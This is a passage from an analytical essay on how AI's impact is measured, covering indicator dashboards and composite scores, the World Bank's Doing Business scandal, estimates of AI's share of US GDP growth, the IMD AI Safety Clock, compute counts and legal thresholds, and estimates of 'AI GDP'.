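The June grades, which used data up to May, were seven neutral, three mild and two strong. By 1 July, only interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild. If the Lab had instead published a single score, with one point for each mild grade and two for each strong one, it would have gone from 7 to 8 out of a possible 24, or from 29% to 33%. Newspapers could have reported that the AI transformation had advanced four points in a month. Readers of the score would not have known that the change came from interest rates, which can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavier government borrowing.

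The score would also have hidden the most interesting pattern in the table. Capital's share of income and the weight of software and R&D in business assets are both rising, while output and productivity grow at roughly their usual pace. In an AI-driven boom, growth in output and productivity should pick up too. A shrinking share of income is worse for workers when the economy grows at its usual pace than when it is booming. An economy with the opposite pattern, rapid productivity growth and a steady capital share, could get the same score and would be much better for most people who live on wages.

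Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They report that investment in data centres has surged, and that AI has raised the prices of goods such as memory chips enough to add to headline inflation, but that its effects on employment and productivity look small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. An indicator that averaged the investment boom with AI's small effect on productivity would show something like "moderate impact", which describes neither well.

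### Choosing the gauges

A dashboard can also show the order in which changes happen. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, sorts public data on AI into three groups: capabilities and costs, firms' investment and adoption, and productivity and labour. The groups follow the sequence that economists associate with general-purpose technologies, in which the technology gets better and cheaper, firms then invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and jobs change last. If the early groups move and the last does not, a reader can suspect a delay, whereas a single total would not show which group had moved. However, the sequence is itself a theory, and a reader who accepts it may treat flat productivity as a delay for many years before considering that the gains might not come.

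Europeans concerned with jobs have drawn up a different list. In June 2026 the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute held a workshop in Brussels where economists, civil servants and campaigners ranked the signals that the EU should watch. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, give the four that came out on top:

- changes in the number of vacancies for junior jobs
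- AI exposure and adoption in each occupation
- changes in the structure of firms that are due to AI
- labour's share of GDP

Only labour's share has a counterpart in Stanford's table, which gives capital's share instead. The Lab built its tracker to look for explosive growth and follows adoption and young workers' employment on separate dashboards, while the Brussels participants were looking for harm to workers. Their list is closer to what most voters worry about, but it is harder to fill in. Measuring changes in firms "due to AI" requires first separating AI's effect from everything else. The participants warned that people often mistake exposure for a risk of losing one's job, and that evidence on adoption is self-reported by workers and firms. AI companies have better data on usage, but they benefit if employers believe that AI at work is inevitable. Goodger and Wierzbicka therefore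 want companies to be legally required to give researchers access.

Adoption data also show why it can help to put several measures of the same thing side by side. Among the surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab collects, two show the use of generative AI at work climbing towards 50%, while another shows it falling. Anyone who published only one of these surveys would show readers a clear rise or a clear fall, depending on which they chose.

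### The weights in readers' heads

The most serious objection to dashboards comes from Marc Fleurbaey, an economist who advised the UN group. In *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), he argues that nobody can make decisions from a dashboard without combining its readings. If a government's decisions are consistent with one another, they imply a ranking of outcomes that a formula can represent. A government that spends its last €100 million on retraining workers instead of on AI-assisted cancer screening has weighed jobs against health, even if it doesn't say so. The makers of a composite index have to write such weights down, while a minister using a dashboard can leave them unstated, so that nobody can check them.

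The argument is right that every decision needs weights, but different decisions need different weights, so no single number suits them all. The driver in the commission's comparison does trade speed against fuel, since driving more slowly saves petrol. But how much speed to give up depends on the distance to the next petrol station, which the manufacturer cannot know when designing the car.

Fleurbaey also recommends several summary indices rather than one, because people disagree about how to compare lives and how much priority the worst-off deserve. Each index would represent one main school of thought and come with a dashboard showing which components changed it. A utilitarian might follow average life satisfaction, while an egalitarian would look mainly at the people who are worst off. AI could raise one of these measures while lowering the other, and both could be correct.

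Another objection is that choosing which indicators to display already weights them, since any left out get a weight of zero. Stanford's tracker has none on health, safety or politics. Half of its indicators concern capital and only three concern growth and productivity, so a reader who counts grades will give capital twice the weight of growth. Without the three indicators on computing equipment, software and R&D, the July tally would have been six neutral, two mild and one strong, which sounds much less dramatic. Still, a missing indicator is easier to notice than a questionable weight inside a formula. It is also easier to correct, because adding an indicator leaves the other series unchanged, while adding a component to a composite index changes its past values.

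People can also quote whichever indicator suits them. An investor can accurately cite Stanford's figures on the capital share, while a sceptic accurately cites its figures on productivity. Britain tracks 59 indicators of well-being, according to the United Nations, and with that many a government can nearly always find one that has improved. The usual safeguard is to fix the list and the grading rules in advance and publish all the indicators together. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants national statistical offices to publish such dashboards every year, along with any known limitations and changes of method, and wants independent analysis where governments have a conflict of interest.

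These rules make selective quotation easy to spot, but only for people who look at the table. Ul Haq worried that most people would not, and the UN group's findings partly support this. People it consulted warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default, and the group acknowledges that earlier alternatives to GDP had little influence on policy. It finds that well-being measures last longer where governments have built them into routine work such as budgeting, as Italy and New Zealand have. Dashboards seem to work better for officials who have to use them than for the general public.

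Even the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard sums up its twelve grades in one headline, "no decisive evidence of transformation", and that is the phrase a journalist will quote. The Lab explains in detail how it grades each indicator but gives no rule for getting from the grades to the verdict, so the verdict is in effect a composite index with unpublished weights. It stayed the same when the grade for interest rates moved to mild, and outsiders cannot tell how many more indicators would have to move before it changed.

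In the Lab's defence, its verdict is cautiously worded and avoids false precision, and readers who disagree can check the grades behind it. It would still be better for the Lab to announce in advance which readings would change the verdict. A finding of explosive growth, for example, would clearly require at least that output growth rise above its normal range, regardless of the other eleven indicators.

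## The case that headline numbers are political tools

Economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab use no published rule to decide when the evidence of transformation is decisive. They have no obvious reason to bias that judgement, but some publishers of headline numbers do. The most sceptical people in this debate therefore first ask who designed a number and who gains when others believe it. They care less about accuracy, because even an accurate number gives an advantage to whoever chose what to count.

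### Deciding without seeming to decide

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to calculation when they are too weak to rely on their own judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which defended its dams and harbours against railways, electricity companies and rival agencies with increasingly detailed cost-benefit calculations. French state engineers, who had more prestige and faced fewer challenges, could rely more on their own discretion. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Dams still helped some people and flooded others, but opponents now had to dispute the calculations.

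The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry watched experts build international measures of violence against women and human trafficking. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) she describes "data inertia", the tendency to measure what is already counted, and "expertise inertia", the tendency of experienced indicator builders to dominate the making of new ones. The first AI Index, which tracked conference attendance and venture capital, is a mild case of data inertia.

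In *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (2012), written with the lawyers Kevin Davis and Benedict Kingsbury, Merry also argued that indicators are a way of governing. Whoever designs one sets a standard of good performance and judges others by it, much as a lawmaker does, but no parliament votes on the standard. Critics have to take their objections to technical committees, which many lack the money or training to do. Sometimes lawmakers adopt the number, as the EU did when it used training compute to help decide which AI models face extra duties.

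### Doing Business

The most influential example is the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which launched in 2003 and ran for nearly two decades. The Bank soon added an overall ranking of countries by how easy it was to run a company there, and the 2020 edition covered 190 economies. Staff asked local lawyers, accountants and officials how an imaginary firm would fare in ten areas, such as registering the company, getting electricity, paying taxes and enforcing a contract. In most countries they considered only the largest business city. They scored each answer from 0 for the worst performance to 100 for the best, averaged the ten areas with equal weights, and ranked the countries.

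These steps contained political choices. Lowering company taxes raised a country's score until the taxes reached a set floor, and the score did not count what the taxes paid for. Voters and politicians ordinarily argue about how heavily to tax companies, but a minister who asks how to climb the ranking has already accepted that lower taxes are better.

In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018 in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Narendra Modi wanted India in the top 50, and it climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition, although the Bank measured only Delhi and Mumbai. The Bank had no mandate to write any country's business laws, but *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments changed regulations, and sometimes reorganised their civil services, in response to the ranking.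 It also found, in an experiment with portfolio managers, that a country's rank influenced what investors thought of it.

The World Bank had awkward relations with the countries it ranked in its Doing Business report. They owned the Bank and borrowed from it, and some paid it for advice on reform. In 2013 an independent panel led by Trevor Manuel, a former South African finance minister, recommended dropping the overall ranking, but the Bank kept it.

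In June 2020 Bank staff reported irregularities in the data internally, and the Bank suspended publication that August. Its review found that staff had altered figures for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China was ranked 78th but should have been 85th, and Azerbaijan was ranked 34th but should have been 28th. The alterations changed Saudi Arabia's rank by only one place, but they helped put it at the top of the list of most improved countries.

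The law firm WilmerHale, which the World Bank hired to investigate, concluded in September 2021 that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to improve China's position in the *Doing Business* ranking. At the time of the alleged pressure, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Georgieva, who was running the International Monetary Fund when the report came out, rejected the findings about her role. The Fund's board kept her in post, saying the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The Bank closed *Doing Business* on the day it released the report.

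China gained seven places from a change of less than one point on the 100-point scale. Where many countries have similar scores, a small adjustment moves a country many places, which makes rankings tempting to adjust. This supports the sceptics, but the episode also contains a point against them, because staff could recognise the Chinese figures as wrong when the Bank had a published method that somebody had departed from.

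Its successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank now scores regulations, public services and how things work in practice separately, and it publishes no overall ranking. It surveys companies as well as experts, releases the underlying data, and counts some protections for workers and the public as well as convenience for firms. The result is close to a dashboard. This removes the single number a government would most want to change, but it also attracts less publicity.

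### AI's share of American growth

Nobody seems to have falsified anything in the dispute over how much AI spending contributed to US economic growth in 2025. The disagreement comes mostly from the treatment of imports. Economists calculate GDP from spending as follows:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a technology company buys $3 million of servers from abroad and pays American builders $1 million to house them. Investment rises by $4 million and imports rise by $3 million, so GDP rises by $1 million. An economist could report the gross contribution of $4 million, which counts only the investment, or the net contribution of $1 million, which subtracts the imports.

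The best-known figure is gross. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 came from investment in software and information processing equipment. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of growth over the first nine months of 2025, a figure the press widely quoted.

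Shira Ovide's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, published in the *Washington Post* on 23 February 2026, reported that a growing number of forecasters thought estimates of AI's contribution to US growth were overstated. Goldman Sachs put the contribution at "basically zero". Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that much of the spending added to the GDP of Taiwan and Korea instead, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*. Edwards (2026), also published on 23 February, reported in *Fortune* that Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, saw "a meaningful boost to GDP".

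The most transparent calculation is in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). They estimate that technology investment net of imports added about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualised growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Without subtracting imports, the first-quarter figure would have been above 1 point. They put the average contribution at around 20% of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures work out at nearer 15%. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points over the same quarters.

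Their figures also show why a share of growth makes a poor headline. GDP shrank at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter, so AI's share of growth that quarter has no sensible meaning. For the first half as a whole, the net share is 0.9 points out of 3.2, or 28%. Small changes in the rest of the economy change that percentage a lot, even if AI spending stays the same.

| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Contribution |
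|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of growth |
| Patro and Rubinton | First nine months of 2025 | No | 39% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | About 20% of growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |

Subtracting imports is right when measuring how much American output grew because of AI spending, but the result is still uncertain. Carpinelli and colleagues note that official statistics may miss some purchases of AI servers and some of the income that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the 2025 contribution at 0.4 points as officially measured and 0.6 with better measurement. Economists also have to choose which categories count as AI, because the national accounts have no line for it. Soto and colleagues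 explain that the figure for computers includes ordinary office machines, and the figure for power facilities includes work unrelated to data centres.

Donald Trump and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the AI boom to support different arguments. In November 2025, according to Gizmodo, Trump wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that state regulation threatened it. Cato pointed out that the boom relied on nearly tariff-free imports and used it to argue for free trade. A large gross figure helps Trump's argument, while Cato's works with either a gross or a net figure because it depends on the imports themselves.

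The original claim was still being repeated after it had been corrected. In April 2026, two months after the *Post*'s article, a Richmond Fed magazine reported that AI investments had accounted for "nearly 92 percent of GDP growth" in early 2025. The magazine also attributed to AI a figure that Furman had given for all information processing equipment and software. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, still gives a gross figure for the second quarter of 2026, 50.2% of growth over the year, but he then subtracts imports from a narrower measure.

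Other economists have since improved the method, and a July 2026 note by Soto and colleagues does so by subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the note's result for the first quarter of 2026, when AI-related spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1%, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. That is 35% of growth, compared with about 56% before subtracting imports. Furman, who produced the most quoted large estimate, has now also produced one of the small ones. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate an America without the data centre boom. He found that the boom alone had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices.

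This case only partly fits the sceptics' theory. The 92% figure looked like a fact but rested on a hidden choice, as Davis, Kingsbury and Merry would predict. However, its author did not control the data or how others used the number, and the critics needed only public statistics to challenge it.

### The AI Safety Clock

Nobody can challenge the AI Safety Clock in this way. IMD, a Swiss business school, launched the clock in September 2024 to show how close humanity is to midnight. IMD (2025) defines midnight as the moment when "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. The school uses the term for highly capable AI systems that act without human oversight. IMD (2024) defined midnight slightly differently, as the point when such AI could "inflict significant harm on humanity".

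| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models |
| December 2024 | 26 | First breakthroughs in AI agents; defence ties |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models; American deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | Companies deploying agents at scale; AI weapons |
| March 2026 | 18 | Agents in mainstream use; military AI |

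The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds on a private dashboard and read expert reports. They consider AI's sophistication, its autonomy and its ability to act in the physical world, as well as regulation, which can in principle move the clock back. They combine all this with expert judgement. IMD publishes no formula or weights, and it has not yet put numbers on the three attributes, though it says it aims to.

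It is therefore impossible to say what a minute on IMD's clock represents. It isn't a unit of time, because IMD denies that it is forecasting a date, and it isn't a probability either. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months. At that rate it would reach midnight in about August 2028, but that date would mean nothing. Nobody can reconstruct the size of a move either. IMD (2026) justifies the latest two-minute move with, among other things, four leading models released within 25 days, Ukrainian drone production and a company that cut 40% of its staff. It also mentions that the EU had begun to enforce its AI law, which ought to count in the other direction, but doesn't indicate by how much. With the same evidence, other experts could have moved the clock by five minutes or left it alone.

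IMD has interests of its own, though nothing suggests that it sets the clock in bad faith. It says it wants to "drive public discourse, influence policy, and engage business leaders", and it sells executives courses on AI. The centre that launched the clock carried the name of TONOMUS, a Saudi technology company, although IMD says the views are its authors' own.

The model for such headline numbers is the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin* in Chicago in 1945 and introduced the clock in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight (*Only 85 Seconds from "Extinction"*, from the Chinese news site ifeng, 2026). Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew it, said she chose seven minutes because it looked good to her. The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board sets the clock every year after reviewing nuclear weapons, climate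 change, pandemics and disruptive technologies, including AI. In January 2026 the board moved it to 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been to midnight.

The Doomsday Clock has one advantage over IMD's clock, because its keepers have moved it back as well as forward, while IMD has only ever moved its clock towards midnight. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, the Doomsday Clock was set at 17 minutes to midnight. But it is a weak measure too. It stood at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the next year the *Bulletin* moved it back to 12. Since 2020 its keepers have given the time in seconds, partly because so few minutes were left.

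Both clocks are better understood as the opinions of people who follow the subject closely. These opinions are legitimate, and the Doomsday Clock does draw attention to real dangers. But a clock face makes an opinion look like a measurement. IMD could reduce this problem by publishing each expert's setting, so that readers could see how much the experts disagree.

### Numbers for outsiders

People without power also use numbers, and they often need them more than the powerful do. A ministry can ignore a complaint that things are bad more easily than a table showing that they are worse than in a neighboring country. Porter's own history supports this reply. If officials calculate because outsiders distrust them, their calculations are partly a concession that gives those outsiders something they can check.

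In 2025, a group of researchers in the United States and Australia applied this argument to AI when they proposed an AI Power Disparity Index. They believe that control over AI is becoming concentrated in a few companies, and that measuring this would make it easier to contest. As precedents they cite the Human Development Index and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which American competition authorities use to judge mergers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. A market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. A company that dislikes the result can go to court and argue that the authorities have defined the market wrongly.

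The proposed index would cover at least four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. For each pair, it would record what resources one group has (such as data or money), how it can use them to influence the other, which of the other's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each would give up by exerting or resisting that influence. For example, a company might fund university research to steer what academics study. The researchers recommend using the Delphi method to choose the exact measures. In this method, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one. Anonymity is meant to stop prestigious participants from dominating.

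The sceptics could fairly reply that technology companies would help design a measure of their own power, and that anonymity does little to reduce Merry's expertise inertia, because somebody still has to choose the experts and write the questions. The proposal is also only a concept and has no data yet. Its designers themselves warn that reducing power to one figure is a familiar mistake, and they want a profile for each group with a written report alongside.

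Existing indices give some evidence that outsiders can use numbers to put pressure on companies. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academics score AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 between October 2023 and May 2024, as companies published more or gave the researchers new information. It fell back to around 40 in the 2025 edition, which used revised criteria. So public scoring may push companies to disclose more, but only temporarily.

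### What would tell the two views apart

Sceptics and defenders of headline numbers agree that people use them in politics, but disagree about whether they mostly strengthen those who publish them or those who want to hold the publishers to account. Researchers can look for evidence on this question.

Independent researchers could recalculate published indicators from the raw data and check whether the errors favour the publisher's funders and friends. The World Bank's own review did this for *Doing Business* and found altered data for four economies, which suggests interference in particular cases rather than a wholly invented ranking. Recalculation would not catch bias in an indicator's design, such as how it treats taxes. To find that, researchers would have to compare the ranking with others built on different but equally defensible choices and see who gains from the differences.

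Researchers could also follow what people do after a correction. If those who cited 92% changed their policy arguments once the net estimates appeared, they had based those arguments on the number, while if they kept the argument and found another number, they had used 92% only to support a position they already held. The *Richmond Fed* example shows only that an old figure stayed in use, possibly through carelessness.

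The claim that a number makes a choice look like a fact is the easiest to test directly. Researchers could show some officials the AI Safety Clock's setting and give others the same judgement in words, for instance that a group of business school experts thinks the danger has grown since last September. They could then ask both groups what they would want to know before acting on it. If the officials who saw the clock asked less often who had made the judgement and how, the sceptics would be right that a headline number can make a judgement look like a fact, even when its publisher is honest.

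## Does computing power track AI's impact?

The AI Safety Clock reflects the judgement of a few experts. But compute, the number of calculations that chips perform, is a physical quantity that people outside AI companies can estimate. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and fill buildings that use as much electricity as a city, so a company can't easily hide the ones it has or pretend to have more.

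Compute is also an early indicator, because companies order chips and reserve electricity long before they train the models that will run on them. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI regards growing compute as the main physical trend behind progress at the leading companies. If more compute makes systems more capable, and more capable systems change more lives, a count of chips could give governments years of warning.

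Moneywise's *GDI could become the hottest new metric for measuring economies* reports that the bank Morgan Stanley has suggested a measure called Gross Domestic Intelligence, which would rate countries partly on their data centres, hardware and computing power. The United States would presumably rank first, since it hosts ten times as many AI data centres as any other country. But it lags behind many countries in adopting generative AI, so the measure would not show where people use AI most.

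### Counting chips and watts

No public register of AI chips exists, so researchers have to estimate the total. One method is to work from sales, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how this is done for each manufacturer. For example, AMD disclosed that it earned more than $5 billion from AI chips in 2024. If the average price was $12,500, it sold about 400,000 of them. The researchers don't know the average price, so they take a price range for each model from press reports and analysts, then run many simulations to see how much the estimate could vary.

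Other companies disclose less. You and colleagues estimate the number of Google chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps Google make them. Their estimate for Amazon relies heavily on satellite data about two large data centres. For Huawei, they compare other analysts' estimates for 2025, which range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

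The other way is to start from electricity. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same speed on paper. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion simple operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives totals of 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025. Power roughly tripled each year while compute roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more with each watt. That works out to about 1,900 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025.

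These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's true figure for 2025 between 1.25 and 2.19 million, and Google DeepMind's between 1.0 and 2.5 million, since outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Worldwide, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Errors of this size make it risky to rank companies, but they matter much less for the trend, because the world's stock tripled in 2025.

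The H100-equivalent is also a proxy. It compares chips by their peak arithmetic speed, but a chip running a large model often waits for data from memory or from other chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that accounts for these delays.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used compute to decide which AI models need closer attention. They measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one multiplication). CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that under the EU's AI Act, a model that can generate text, images, audio or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk, so the developer must assess and reduce its risks and report serious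 incidents.

These rules have applied since August 2025. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission still gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October by its research service. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

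American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses the same number and counts compute for later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same two thresholds from 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

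A single H100 running at its rated speed would need about 160 years to perform 10^25 operations. OpenAI's whole fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have done it in about 48 minutes, and could have reached California's threshold in eight hours. Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, and the fleet has other work, but the thresholds are clearly no longer near the most computation a leading company can put into a training run.

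### What the thresholds miss

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. The standard estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year (Ho et al., 2024). At that rate, if a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year, one with the same ability would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^24 the year after that, which is below even the EU's threshold.

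The compute used to train the leading companies' largest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so less than two years of growth separates the EU's threshold from California's. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers models that have become ordinary and misses models that need less compute to do what once took a frontier model.

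Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. It is the same whether ten people use a model or a billion do, which is a serious fault in a measure of impact. Developers can also get better answers from a model by using more compute each time it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this among four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to reach frontier performance without crossing a compute threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. California's rule on later training covers some of these methods, but neither California nor the EU counts the compute that a finished model uses.

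Small models can be dangerous too. In the law itself, the California legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law.

The compute used to train a particular model is also hard to verify. Regulators rely on what developers report about their own training, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check it. Compute is hard to fake only when it is measured as the total stock of chips. A satellite photo of a data centre doesn't show which model the chips inside trained, or for how long.

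Researchers who want international limits on AI disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures for training compute. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Some of this thousandfold difference reflects how much risk each proposal would allow, but it also suggests that nobody can yet tell how dangerous a model is from the amount of compute used to train it.

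Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Regulators can't examine every model, so they need a simple test to pick out the few that deserve a closer look. A developer can apply a compute test before training begins, but can't test capabilities until a model exists. Somebody must still be able to correct the filter's mistakes. In the EU, a developer above the 10^25 threshold can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that would make it a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk itself, revise the threshold or add other benchmarks, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change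 the state's definitions.

This is a good defence of thresholds in law, but it doesn't support using compute as a headline indicator. A threshold can work well as a filter without measuring how much a model changes the world, as long as few dangerous models fall below it. California's incident reports will provide little evidence on whether that condition holds, because the state requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving models above the threshold but only encourages them to report incidents involving smaller ones.

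### From compute to "AI GDP"

Raw compute may be a poor guide to AI's impact, but economists have tried to convert it into a better one. In the fullest attempt, *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate how much AI the United States produces and treat AI as if it were a country with its own GDP.

One estimate of spending on compute starts with projections of data centres' electricity use. Combining these with the power each type of chip draws and the mix of chips in use gives the number of hours the chips ran. Multiplying the hours for each type of chip by its rental price gives the spending. Because the estimate is based on chip use rather than sales, it includes free chatbots, which ordinary GDP leaves out.

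| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | $90.5bn | $219.2bn | 142% | 2.4 |
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 3.4m | 10.7m | 214% | 3.1 |
| Quality-adjusted AI production | | | 2,271% | 23.7 |
| AI GDP, current dollars | $102.5bn | $250.7bn | 145% | 2.4 |
| Real AI GDP, 2023 dollars | $1.1tn | $31.2tn | 2,658% | 27.6 |

Compute grew faster than spending because each dollar bought about 30% more compute than the year before. Korinek and McKelvey need a deflator to adjust for quality, and that adjustment raises the figure from 214% to 2,271%.

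They assume that companies use half of their compute for training and research and half for inference, which means running finished models. They take inference prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many different models and prices them per token, a fragment of a word. They sort models into tiers by test scores and track the price of the cheapest model in each tier. That price fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. However, models now write answers about 2.2 times as long to the same test questions, and customers pay for every token, so the effective price fell about 16-fold (35 divided by 2.2).

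The growth in inference output then follows:

growth in spending × fall in price = 2.42 × 15.9 = 38.5

The published 3,754% increase is the product of two factors. The factor of 2.42 reflects spending or imputed rent on chips, and the other is the deflator.

The estimate for training is the growth in compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If the compute needed for the same performance falls by 65% a year, each unit of compute does about 2.9 times as much. Multiplying this by the 3.14-fold growth in compute gives roughly 9, and the published increase is 788%, or 8.9-fold. The figure for all AI production is the simple average of the two increases, (38.5 + 8.9) / 2 = 23.7, or growth of 2,271%.

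The result depends on the type of average, as it did for the HDI. The geometric mean of the same two numbers is 18.5, which would make the headline figure 1,750%.

To get from production to AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all the data centres and AI labs are on an island. The island sells AI services to the rest of the economy and invests in new models. It imports electricity and human labour. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports:

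- Training compute: +$109.6 billion
- AI services: +$164.4 billion
- Electricity: −$11.9 billion
- Labour for AI services: −$11.0 billion
- Data centre labour: −$0.4 billion

The total for 2025 is $250.7 billion, about as much as American passenger airlines take in. Several of the figures behind it are rough assumptions. The figure for services is 1.5 times the spending on inference, and labour for services is 10% of it. Real AI GDP grew even faster than production, mainly because the imports that the formula subtracts grew more slowly than output.

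### $251 billion or $31.2 trillion

The AI island's 2025 output was worth $250.7 billion at 2025 prices and $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices. The first figure is 0.8% of the second, so AI of a given quality cost about 125 times less in 2025 than in 2023.

A hypothetical firm spent $1,000 on AI in 2023, and in 2025 the same work costs it $8. If the firm raises its budget to $6,000, roughly matching the growth in spending across the AI economy, it gets about 750 times as much work done. At 2023 prices, that work would have cost $750,000. Statisticians use this method for computers, but a firm with a budget of $1,000 would never have paid $750,000, and it uses so much AI now because the price collapsed.

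The same is true of the whole economy. The $31.2 trillion figure for real AI GDP measures quantity. It exceeds the roughly $28 trillion that the United States produced in 2023, but AI was clearly not worth more to Americans than everything else they made. The $251 billion figure is much closer to what buyers paid, though it is estimated from rental prices and includes services that companies gave away.

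### How much rests on the assumptions

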